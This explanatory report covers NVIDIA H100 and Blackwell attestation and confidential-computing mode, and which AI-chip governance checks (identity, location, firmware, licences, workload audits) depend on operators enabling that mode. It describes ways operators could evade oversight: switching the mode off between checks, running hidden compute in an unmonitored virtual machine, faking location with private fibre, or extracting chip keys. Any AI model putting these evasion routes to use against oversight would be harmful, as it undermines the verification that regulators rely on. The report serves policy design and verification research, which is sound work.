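# Does governing deployed AI chips depend on operators enabling GPU confidential-computing mode?

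## What does GPU attestation prove, and what does confidential-computing mode add?

Some proposals for governing AI would attach rules to the data-center GPUs used to train and run large AI models, including GPUs already installed. Such a rule might require a chip to stay in one country, or forbid its use for training a model above a certain size. Enforcing either rule requires evidence from the chip. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, starting with the H100, can produce signed evidence about their own state, and the usual way to obtain it has been through a setting called confidential-computing mode. This mode isolates a workload so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. It is off by default, and the operator, who administers the servers, decides whether to turn it on. The operator is often also the party that a rule would bind.

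In attestation, a device sends signed measurements of its state, and a verifier compares them with known-good values. NVIDIA offers it mainly to customers who want proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware (the low-level software inside the chip) before they trust it with private data or a valuable model. In that setting, the verifier works for the customer, who distrusts the data center's owner. A regulator or a treaty body could take the customer's place, though it would distrust the owner for a different reason.

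### Keys, boot code and known-good values

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. So the verifier needs to know that the private key is inside a genuine GPU and that nobody else has a copy.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the private key. The private key and the first boot code, which nobody can change once the chip is made, form the root of trust on which all the GPU's later signed claims depend. A verifier has nothing earlier to check this root against, so it has to trust NVIDIA's manufacturing process.

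From there the GPU goes through secure boot, in which each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before handing over control. NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the sequence, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 from driver code, patents, intercepted messages and a post by an NVIDIA engineer. In this account, a small security processor starts first, then the processor that manages the GPU's resources, then a third that appears to switch on confidential-computing mode and write the attestation report. An NVIDIA conference talk attributed those last two jobs to the first processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues could not determine which account is right, but they say the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

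Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but it doesn't show which signed version is running, and an old version may have a known flaw. The GPU therefore also performs measured boot, in which it computes a hash of each component it loads and keeps the hashes for the attestation report. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes at all.

The GPU signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with the fused key. It derives this pair by mixing its fused secret with certain firmware measurements, then uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Nertney adds that the derivation is deterministic and happens at each full reset of the chip. A GPU that boots different firmware therefore derives a different attestation key, which ties the signature to the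 firmware as well as to the chip.

The attestation certificate is the lowest in a chain of five. Above it is the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual chip, then a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. The lower two come from the GPU, and the upper three come from the driver, the software on the CPU side that controls the GPU. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate, so, as Gu and colleagues observed, NVIDIA's verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy.

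A valid signature shows which GPU made a report, but not when. An operator could record a good report on Monday, load old firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report to anyone who asks. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, that the GPU has to include in what it signs. The verifier can then reject an old report because it contains the wrong nonce.

The verifier compares the hashes with reference measurements, the known-good values NVIDIA publishes for each release. NVIDIA provides these in signed files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. A match means that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA expects for that release. The verifier judges separately whether the release is secure, by deciding which versions to accept.

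### One H100 attestation from start to finish

Suppose an operator has turned on confidential-computing mode for one H100 and assigned that GPU to a customer's virtual machine. The driver inside the virtual machine has already opened an encrypted session with the GPU, and the customer now wants to check the GPU before sending it any work. Nertney describes this check in thirty steps, summarized below.

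1. The customer's attestation software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU through the driver.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements, signed with the attestation key. On the H100 the measurements fill 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
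3. The software forwards the report, the certificates and the nonce to a verifier. This can be a program running in the customer's own virtual machine, or it can be NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA runs in the cloud.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA status service whether the company has revoked any certificate along the way. A revoked certificate ends the process.
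5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the right one. NVIDIA's cloud service keeps each nonce for 24 hours and turns away a second request that pairs the same nonce with the same device.
6. Using the version numbers in the report, the verifier fetches the matching reference measurements, checks NVIDIA's signature on those files too, and compares them with the GPU's measurements.
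7. The verifier issues a signed result with an expiry time. The customer's software checks that signature and applies the customer's own policy, which may be stricter than NVIDIA's.
8. If the customer is satisfied, the customer's software marks the GPU as ready, and only then will the GPU accept work.

The order varies slightly between verifiers. The local verifier that Gu and colleagues traced finishes with the certificates before it requests the report, while the cloud service receives both together.

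A failure at step 6 need not mean an attack. Intel, whose attestation service covers NVIDIA GPUs, gives a sample result for two GPUs in one server (Intel, 2026). One passes, and the other fails because its driver and VBIOS do not match the versions in the reference files. Tampering could cause that mismatch, but so could a botched update. Intel leaves the response to the party relying on the result, who may tolerate the mismatch, quarantine the GPU or take it offline. A regulator would also need a policy for such cases, which would probably be common in a large fleet.

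Step 8 would give a government little control over an operator. NVIDIA notes that the ready state matters only when confidential-computing mode is on, and that the GPU does not enter it automatically after a successful check. The user, or the software that manages the machines, has to issue a command. This step protects a customer from starting work on an unverified GPU, but it does not restrict an operator who leaves the mode off.

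The exchange also depends on NVIDIA at several points. A verifier can do the comparison locally instead of using NVIDIA's cloud service, but the local verifier in Intel's service still fetches reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. Nertney mentions an option for sites with no outside connection but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

### What the mode adds

Everything so far concerns the identity and condition of the GPU. The mode is there to protect what runs on it.

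With the mode off, an administrator on the host machine can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through windows that the GPU exposes over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. Turning the mode on puts a firewall on that link. Gu and colleagues measured the effect by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and about 80% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still gave non-zero values. The researchers have asked NVIDIA what those fields are for.

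The same firewall closes off a protected region of GPU memory. Once a compute engine on the GPU has accessed data in this region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it. Data in the region is not encrypted until it leaves the chip. The GPU has to work on unencrypted data, and its memory sits in the same package as the processor, where NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical attack tools.

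Data constantly moves between the CPU and the GPU, since the CPU supplies the GPU's programs and inputs. The two sides agree on a shared secret when the driver opens its session, and they derive their working keys from it (Gu and colleagues list 44 for the H100). The sender encrypts each batch of data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides and the host can access. The receiver copies the batch out, checks it for alterations and decrypts it. Each message uses a new counter value, so a copied message fails the check if someone resends it. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, can skip the staging buffer and encrypt on the link itself if the CPU also supports this. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, expect that method to be faster.

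These protections would be of little use if the operator could read the data before it reached the GPU. NVIDIA's design therefore needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU side, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host cannot access. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The CVM holds the customer's program and data, runs the GPU driver and controls the GPU's configuration. Intel says that a GPU alone "is not a complete TEE". A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the industry's term for an isolated space that outsiders can attest.

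The CVM also brings a second attestation report, which the CPU produces and which covers software. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes the report's fields. One field holds a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and four registers collect further measurements at runtime. Another field holds 64 bytes of data that the customer can choose, such as a nonce or the hash of a public key. For virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, the draft adds details of the guest operating system, including its version, whether secure boot was on and whether kernel debugging was enabled.

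A valid CVM report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the CVM is using that GPU. An operator might pair a genuine CVM with the report of a GPU in another rack while a different GPU does the work. Kostal and colleagues therefore require the verifier to establish a cryptographic link between the CPU, the virtual machine and every GPU before anyone releases a secret to them. Their format records the outcome as true, false or unknown. They treat the result as valid only for the moment of collection, so if someone plugs in another GPU afterwards, the whole attestation has to start again.

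### The off, on and developer settings

The H100 has three confidential-computing settings, which NVIDIA calls CC-Off, CC-On and CC-DevTools. Nertney describes CC-Off as "Standard H100 operation", with none of the encryption paths or firewalls active. CC-On activates all of them and blocks the channels technicians normally use for remote management and hardware debugging, except for basic information on the card's health.

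The developer setting keeps the encryption and staging buffers but lets programmers use the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy its parts are. Programmers need these counters to make a program run faster, but an attacker could use them to infer what someone else's program is doing, so the "on" setting disables them. The developer setting appears in the attestation report, and a verifier worried about leaks should refuse a GPU in that state.

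The operator chooses the confidential-computing setting for each GPU through the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, and one server can hold GPUs in different settings. The choice takes effect after a reset, during which the GPU wipes its memory and registers before anyone can use it again. The customer inside the virtual machine can check the setting and decline to continue, but can't choose it.

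### Device evidence and workload evidence

The GPU's attestation report provides device evidence, which shows whether the chip is genuine, which chip it is and which firmware it runs. Workload evidence shows what the chip is computing, such as which program or AI model it is running. The two are easy to confuse because, in commercial use, customers generally collect them together.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verified GPU report can establish. The current version covers the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, and the status of the certificates. It also covers whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. It has no entry for the program, AI model, customer or location, or for how much computing the GPU has done. It also has no separate entry for confidential-computing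 mode. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes Hopper attestation as showing that the GPU runs with the mode on, a conclusion that presumably comes from the configuration measurements.

Attestation would not show whether an H100 in confidential-computing mode was answering questions for a hospital or training a model in breach of a treaty. If two H100s with the same firmware and driver were doing these two jobs, their verified results would differ in the device identifier, the certificates and the nonce, none of which depends on the workload.

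The CPU's report narrows the gap but may not close it. Its measurements cover what the virtual machine started with and whatever the software inside recorded later. In Intel's sample token, the first three runtime registers hold values and the fourth holds only zeros, so nothing had used the fourth. A model loaded after boot appears in the report only if a component inside the virtual machine measures it.

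Schambach and colleagues describe a version of this problem. In many clouds, an administrator of the cluster software can open a command line inside a running CVM and act there with full privileges, even though the CVM passed attestation. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore also measures the application. A module in the guest's kernel, which the CPU's attestation covers, first collects the CVM's and GPU's attestation reports and sends them to a separate policy service. If both pass, the service issues a signing key. The module then hashes the running machine-learning application, signs the hash and sends it to the service, which releases the decryption keys for the data only if a policy written by the customer allows that hash. To use this for governance, somebody would have to write a policy on the regulator's behalf and persuade the operator to run the module.

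| Report | Who signs it | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation report | The GPU, with a key that NVIDIA's certificates vouch for | Device identity and model, driver and VBIOS versions, firmware and configuration measurements, nonce | Program, AI model, user, location, amount of computing |
| CPU report on the CVM (Intel TDX) | The CPU platform, with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for | Initial contents of the virtual machine, runtime measurements, 64 bytes of custom data | The state of the GPU; any program that nothing measured |
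| Composite result | The verifier | Findings on CPU, guest system and GPUs, and in the draft standard whether they are linked | Anything that changes after collection |
| Application measurement, as in EnclaveX | A module inside the CVM | Hash of the running application | What the application does, unless someone has examined the code behind the hash |

Workload evidence needs the mode as well as the CPU's report because an administrator can access GPU memory from the host when the mode is off. If an operator ran an approved program in a CVM but left the GPU unprotected, the CPU's report would describe the program correctly. But the operator could still replace the instructions or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in GPU memory, and the report would no longer reliably show what the GPU computed. The mode's firewall and encrypted transfers extend the CPU's assurance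 to the GPU.

In principle, device evidence doesn't require confidential-computing mode. The fused key and signed firmware are in the chip under every setting, and neither depends on encrypting the customer's data. NVIDIA's firmware and software determine whether a particular GPU will provide a signed report with the mode off, and this differs between Hopper and Blackwell.

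## Which governance checks need the mode to be on?

Checks on the chip itself don't need confidential-computing mode. A regulator needs only device evidence to identify a chip, locate it roughly or check its firmware. The regulator needs both the mode and a confidential virtual machine (CVM) to get signed evidence of which program or AI model ran, or to monitor a workload without seeing private data. Limits enforced by the chip, such as an expiring licence, need new firmware from NVIDIA, which turning on the mode would not provide.

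The table gives the least demanding evidence that would support each check.

| Check | Weakest sufficient evidence | Mode needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and inventory | A fresh nonce signed with a key unique to the chip | No | A register of chips, and some way to find chips that nobody declared |
| Location | A signed reply to a nonce, with the delay measured | No | Trusted servers at known places |
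| Approved firmware | Signed boot measurements | No | Reference measurements and a policy on acceptable versions |
| Limits or licences | Signed boot measurements showing that the limiting firmware is running | No | Firmware that meters work, checks licences and slows the chip |
| Which program or model ran | Linked CPU and GPU reports, plus measurements of the program and model | Yes | A CVM, and someone to examine the code |
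| Monitoring or audits that keep data private | Linked CPU and GPU reports, plus measurements of the monitoring software | Yes, on the machines that do the monitoring | A CVM, and an account of what the other machines are doing |

Each "no" assumes that the GPU will return signed evidence with the mode off. NVIDIA's Corelib library can collect evidence in that state, though what a verifier can obtain differs between Hopper and Blackwell. Each "no" also assumes that an operator who controls the host can't extract the chip's private key or change the measurements before the chip signs them. Since the host can access many of the GPU's registers when the mode is off, this second assumption depends on how well NVIDIA has separated the security hardware from the rest of the chip.

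### Identity and inventory

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from deployable now to speculative. It rates a chip registry as near-term. The registry would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material.

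To check an entry, a verifier could send the GPU a nonce, get it back signed by the chip, and look up the device certificate in the registry. The operator's host machine relays the messages but can't produce the signature, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the host or isolate the GPU's workload. The H100's history also suggests that the key is separate from the mode. The chip reached the market in late 2022 with its key already in place, but NVIDIA's software support for confidential computing arrived only in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company.

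A check like this can establish a minimum number of chips. If 10,000 different GPUs sign fresh nonces, the operator has access to at least 10,000 GPUs, because each has its own key, but it might also have others that never respond. An export regulator mostly wants to know whether the chips it approved are still with the buyer, and a minimum is enough for that. A treaty that caps a country's total computing power also needs a maximum, which would have to be established from sales records, inspections or another source outside the chip. Turning on the mode wouldn't help, because it reveals nothing about GPUs the operator hides.

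### Location

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives location checks as its example of a hardware mechanism that is ready to implement immediately. The checks rely on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how they would work. A landmark sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs its response with its own private key. The landmark then checks the signature and converts the response time into a distance. With several landmarks, a verifier can estimate the chip's position.

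The time a chip takes to return a signed reply limits how far away it can be. Suppose a buyer declares that a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur but has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, a signal from a Kuala Lumpur landmark would need about 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out. The operator can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away, as does the time the GPU takes to sign. Each extra 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 kilometres to the possible distance, though a verifier that knows the shortest possible signing time can subtract it.

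O'Gara and colleagues consider several attacks on location checks. An operator could rent private fibre, which would make a chip look closer to a verifier who had assumed the usual internet delays. An attacker could also interfere with the landmarks' clocks. Or the chip's owner could read out its private key and load it onto another chip in the approved country. Isolating the workload would not stop the timing attacks, and preventing key theft requires a key that the owner can't read, whether the mode is on or off.

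Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of this method on H100s. The landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which suggests a regulator might not need to build its own. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that the method uses the GPU's ability to attest to its identity. The article does not specify whether the GPUs were in confidential-computing mode. They may well have been, since that was the usual way to get a signed report from an H100. The demonstration is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed check, but not that it can do so with the mode off.

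Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. Transformer gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. If location checks need only device evidence, a government wouldn't have to add the cost of running every GPU in confidential-computing mode.

### Approved firmware

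To check a GPU's firmware, the verifier needs NVIDIA's reference measurements and the signed hashes from the GPU's measured boot. Neither depends on what the GPU does after it starts.

A regulator would probably want this evidence alongside the other checks on the chip. Old firmware with a known flaw might let an operator falsify a reply or steal a key, so a location result is only as reliable as the firmware behind it. On the H100 the two are already somewhat connected, because the attestation key depends partly on the firmware.

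### Why papers treat attestation and confidential computing as one thing

Policy papers often attribute evidence to confidential computing when it comes from the chip's identity and boot process. The CNAS researchers, for instance, write that trusted execution environments (TEEs) can prevent someone from falsifying the data a chip sends. They also suggest using TEEs to support claims about a chip's firmware or how much computing a workload used. They list the small processors that verify firmware as a separate security feature, but don't discuss whether those processors could sign evidence without a TEE.

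Ansari likewise treats the H100's fused keys, secure boot and attestation reports as parts of NVIDIA's confidential computing. Ansari also cites earlier work that names the H100's TEE as a possible basis for location checks.

NVIDIA's own explanations can make governance checks seem to need confidential-computing mode. An NVIDIA post introduces the H100's protections by describing what happens when it boots with the mode on. It then lists what establishes the chain of trust: secure and measured boot, an encrypted session with the driver in a CPU TEE, and a signed attestation report. A customer with private data needs all three, but a regulator who only wants to know which firmware a chip loaded has no private workload to protect and needs only the boot measurements and the signature.

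A government could require proof of identity, location and firmware from every operator whose GPUs can sign evidence with confidential-computing mode off, including operators who will never run a confidential workload. If it assumed that all signed evidence came from confidential computing, it might require the mode across a whole fleet just to learn which country the chips were in. Or it might see that most operators leave the mode off and wrongly conclude that no signed evidence is available.

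The CNAS researchers' claim about the amount of computing needs qualifying, because a GPU's report doesn't currently include that amount, whether the mode is on or off. Somebody would have to add a trustworthy meter, which is also the starting point for most proposals to limit what a chip can do.

### Limits and licences

O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing system in which a meter counts something related to AI work, such as clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. The licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of work. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence. In one design that Ansari cites, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses the general idea commercially, selling licences that unlock features on some of its processors.

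The licence scheme prevents some simple forms of cheating. The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that the operator can't change, which lets it reject forged licences. Each licence has a number, and the chip refuses any number lower than the last one it used, so an operator can't go back to an older licence. Each licence also names one chip, which stops the operator from using it on another.

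Confidential-computing mode keeps the host out of a customer's workload, but it has no meter that ends a job and no rule about which jobs may run. An H100 in this mode could train a prohibited model for months, and the mode would make that training harder to inspect.

A limit imposed by firmware could bind an operator who never turned on confidential-computing mode, which is much of its appeal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), think it may be possible to write firmware for existing AI chips that requires occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. The firmware would rely on secure boot and on rollback protection, which would keep the operator from simply going back to an older version without the limit.

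The operator would still have to install the update. The signed measurements in device evidence could show a regulator which GPUs were still running unrestricted firmware, but the regulator would need some other way to make the operator update them.

Such firmware would also need protection from the host. With the mode off, an administrator can change many of the GPU's registers, so a meter stored in one of them would be easy to reset. The firmware would have to store its count somewhere the host can't write, and keep it when the power is cut. Petrie and Aarne describe a physical attack in which an attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check passes when it should fail. A GPU without defences against this could run firmware that NVIDIA never signed.

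The H100 already has performance counters that could serve as meters. Ansari lists counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Confidential-computing mode also disables programmers' access to the counters to prevent leaks, so a monitoring program that read them through the ordinary software tools would stop working when the operator turned the mode on. Firmware might still be able to read the counters internally and sign the totals, but NVIDIA would have to provide that.

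O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting cluster size by capping how many chips each chip may communicate with, a cap that a regulator could adjust remotely. One way to enforce it would be to encrypt all traffic leaving the chip and restrict who gets the decryption keys. Confidential computing on the H100 already uses built-in hardware to encrypt the chip's link to the CPU, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that encrypting the direct links between GPUs would need more hardware. A cluster cap might therefore reuse circuits built for confidential computing, but it would need its own firmware, because an operator could disable a cap that worked only in confidential-computing mode by turning the mode off.

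New circuits could make any of these limits harder to bypass, but GPUs already in use wouldn't have them, so firmware is the realistic option for governing those GPUs. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with these circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

Ansari combines attestation and licensing in one mechanism, "remote attestation via cryptographic licensing". It is rated near-term for versions that build on commercial TEEs, and further research for versions that must withstand a hostile state. Attestation is further along than licensing. NVIDIA GPUs already have the signing key and measured boot, but somebody still has to build the licence check for them.

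Chip licensing and confidential-computing mode could work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the chip's past workloads followed the rules. If that evidence required confidential-computing mode, an operator who left the mode off would eventually lose the use of the chip, so the firmware would be enforcing use of the mode.

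### Which program or model ran

O'Gara and colleagues divide workload checks into three kinds. Compute accounting measures how much computing a job used, workload classification determines whether it was AI training or something else, and detailed verification examines the model or data. Only detailed verification clearly needs confidential-computing mode. For compute accounting, a protected meter and a signature from the chip could be enough, although O'Gara and colleagues would ideally collect the readings inside a TEE or another secure enclave. Classification can use patterns in power, network traffic and processor activity, which operators and cloud providers can record without the mode.

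Petrie and Aarne describe a system for detailed verification that EQTY Lab is developing. Hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a new session key and a record of the software first loaded on the machine. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later for training. An auditor who receives complete logs can use these signatures to check that the software ran as the developer claimed.

This chain depends on keeping the host out of both processors. Without a CVM, an administrator could copy the session key from the machine's memory and use it to sign a false log. Confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. According to Edgeless Systems, the GPU also signs its firmware measurements together with values from the key exchange. This ties the encrypted session to the GPU that produced the report.

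Who controls the host also matters. NVIDIA describes one arrangement, for AI developers that run their own dedicated hosts, that protects the developer from the infrastructure's owner but trusts the developer's host software and administrators. This would be of little use to a regulator whose rule binds the developer. A regulator would need something closer to another arrangement NVIDIA offers, in which a confidential virtual machine isolates the workload from privileged host software. Someone independent would also need to have examined the virtual machine's contents.

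Ansari rates workload attestation with TEEs as needing further research before governments could rely on it, partly because of a lack of support for jobs that span several GPUs. That reason appears out of date, since Intel now lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and B200. Ansari also cites earlier work by Heim and colleagues, who judged that detailed verification wasn't yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data. This objection is harder to dismiss because, although the EQTY Lab method gives an auditor strong reason to believe a log, the developer has to reveal a great deal if the auditor must read all of it.

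Petrie and Aarne also point out that a TEE makes records harder to fake but doesn't stop a developer from running different software outside it. An operator could present an excellent record of one training run and leave out another entirely. Petrie and Aarne conclude that this approach could verify how someone used a chip but couldn't prevent a prohibited use.

### Monitoring and audits that keep data private

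Even without confidential computing, inspectors could find out what a company is running by visiting the data center and examining its code. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today. The mode becomes important when the company or its users have good reason to keep the code and data from inspectors.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) proposes building on products that companies already sell. The post came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's position. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have built AI services in which a user's device checks a server's attestation before sending it any data. This gives the user some confidence that even the company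 running the service can't read the conversation.

An auditor could also use much the same check to confirm that a company runs every request through safety classifiers and logs it. The company would build these steps into its software, which would send any conversation a classifier flagged to another private system for a decision. The auditor would review the code once, then use attestation to confirm that the servers were running it. The conversations could stay private.

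In Tinfoil's design, the CPU's measurement of the confidential virtual machine covers a configuration file and a small program that runs first. That program applies the requirements in the file, collects attestation from the GPUs and adds the results to the report that the CPU hardware signs. A verifier can then check both the software and the GPUs using one report.

An auditor using this method needs both the CVM and the GPU's confidential-computing mode, since an operator with access to GPU memory could read users' conversations or interfere with the classifiers.

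Attesting one CVM doesn't account for everything on the machine, however. Gloria Z notes that an operator could start a second CVM with a different model and no monitoring, and neither CVM could detect the other. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, hiding 1% of the computing power would leave 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for secret work. At that rate, the secret work would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in just under four months. Gloria Z calls the estimate very rough, but it suggests a treaty might have to account for nearly all the computing in a large data center. Power readings and network monitoring might help, although Gloria Z thinks nobody yet has a settled method for bounding the hidden computing tightly enough.

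Another kind of audit could reduce the number of machines that need the mode. In a scheme Gloria Z describes, all of a data center's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the operator commits to a record of it using hashes. The auditor picks a random sample of the traffic. The operator must show that the sample matches the record and must repeat the computation inside a CVM. The auditor can compare the results without seeing the private data or the model. Ansari cites a similar proposal by Shavit, in which both sides agree on a trusted neutral cluster and run the checks there.

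In such a scheme, the mode would have to be on for the machines where the operator repeats the work, but not necessarily for the GPUs that did it originally. A few such machines might serve a large data center. The auditor would rely less on attestation from the main fleet and more on the gateway capturing all the traffic, and on repeated computations producing results that are close enough to compare. This might be easier than turning on the mode everywhere, but Gloria Z notes that researchers have so far demonstrated TEE-based verification with a small model on a CPU, and still need to test it with frontier models.

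FlexHEGs would add hardware to avoid relying on the GPU's confidential-computing mode. Petrie and Aarne mainly propose a separate processor that monitors the AI chip, checks its work against agreed rules and signs a certificate showing whether it complied. An enclosure would protect both from tampering. The processor would keep the private data on site, and outside experts could audit its design more easily than an entire GPU's.

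One version could even conflict with the mode. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging the extra processor into a spare PCIe slot on an existing server and letting it read the GPU's memory directly, but they note that NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks third-party devices from doing this. Unless NVIDIA changed this, a government that chose that design would need operators to leave the mode off.

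## Who switches the mode on, and which systems support it?

Whoever administers the host machine turns confidential-computing mode on, and can turn it off again with the same tool. A server with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs and a suitable AMD or Intel processor needs different settings, recent firmware and a confidential virtual machine (CVM) to run the work in, but no new hardware. NVIDIA's support lists for Hopper and Blackwell only go up to eight GPUs in one server and don't include the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Arm-based Grace CPUs.

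### From off to on

Changing the GPU's setting takes one command, and most of the work is preparing the server. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* gives the procedure for two Hopper servers. The steps for the Intel server are roughly as follows.

1. The administrator restarts the server and opens the BIOS, the settings that a computer reads before it loads an operating system. There the administrator enables memory encryption, Intel's TDX and an older feature that TDX uses for remote attestation.
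2. The administrator runs a setup script that prepares the host operating system for TDX, then restarts the server again.
3. From the host, the administrator runs NVIDIA's administration tool on each GPU. One command makes sure that Protected PCIe, a separate setting for eight-GPU jobs, is off. The next sets confidential-computing mode to on and resets the GPU.
4. The administrator starts a CVM and assigns a GPU to it.
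5. Someone installs the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM and runs a status command, which should print "CC status: ON".

The AMD procedure has different BIOS settings, and the administrator also has to reserve the GPUs for virtual machines in the host's boot configuration.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also puts the driver only inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), not on the host. An operator who now runs jobs directly on the host would have to move them into a CVM to use the mode, which is a bigger change than running a single command.

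The software also has to be fairly new. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) require at least firmware 1.8.0 for H100 and H200 servers and 1.2.0 for B200 servers. That release, which came with driver version 580, also required Linux kernel 6.11 or later on AMD hosts, a modified 6.12 kernel on Intel hosts, and Ubuntu 24.04 inside the CVM. For confidential containers, which package each application in its own small CVM, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires kernel 6.17 or later.

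The firmware update may be harder to undo than turning on the mode. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. An operator who updated to satisfy a regulator could turn the mode off the next day, but might not be able to restore the old firmware.

NVIDIA advertises the mode as needing no code changes and says that customers can secure a workload "with a few keystrokes". In its FAQ, NVIDIA claims this only for "many supported workloads". The August 2025 release notes list dozens of programming functions that don't work in the mode, including those that let a program register ordinary host memory for direct use by the GPU. NVIDIA expects 11 of its sample programs to fail. Operators running standard AI software may never run into these limits, but a regulator should expect some operators to ask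 for exemptions.

### Who can turn it off, and who would notice

Replacing "on" with "off" in the same command turns the mode off. Hailu notes that the setting survives reboots and power cuts, so it stays as the administrator last set it.

When a customer rents a virtual machine, the cloud provider's administrator controls the GPU's confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* separates the jobs of hardware administrator, host administrator and virtual machine user, and says that cloud customers need not consider how to configure the GPU's mode. A rule that told these customers to turn the mode on would therefore apply to people who can't do so. An AI company that rents whole servers and runs the host software itself would probably control the setting.

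A remote verifier can tell whether a GPU is in confidential-computing mode at the time of a check. In *Does H800 support HCC?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a successful attestation meant that the mode was running, and the answer was "For the most part, yes", with the possible exception of the command that marks the GPU as ready for work. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in the developer setting fails attestation.

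Nothing alerts the verifier when an administrator turns the mode off later. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that in commercial use, attestation typically happens only once, at startup, though the company recommends regular checks in its release notes. Even regular checks can miss periods when the mode is off. If a GPU passes on two successive Mondays, the operator could have had the mode off from Tuesday to Sunday without the second report showing it. This is because the GPU's attestation key is the same after every reset if the firmware hasn't changed, and the claims in a verified report don't include a count of resets.

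The change involves a reset that ends the GPU's session with the driver, so software inside the CVM would lose its GPU. A verifier in constant contact with that software could detect the loss, but a crash or a repair would look much the same.

Surprise checks would help more. If an operator turned the mode off for six hours every day and a verifier challenged the GPU once a day at a random time, each challenge would have a one-in-four chance of landing in the unprotected period. The deadline for replying would have to be too short for the operator to switch the mode back on. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one challenge landing in that period would be above 99.9%. The operator could still blame a missed reply on maintenance, so the verifier would need a rule about how many missed replies to accept.

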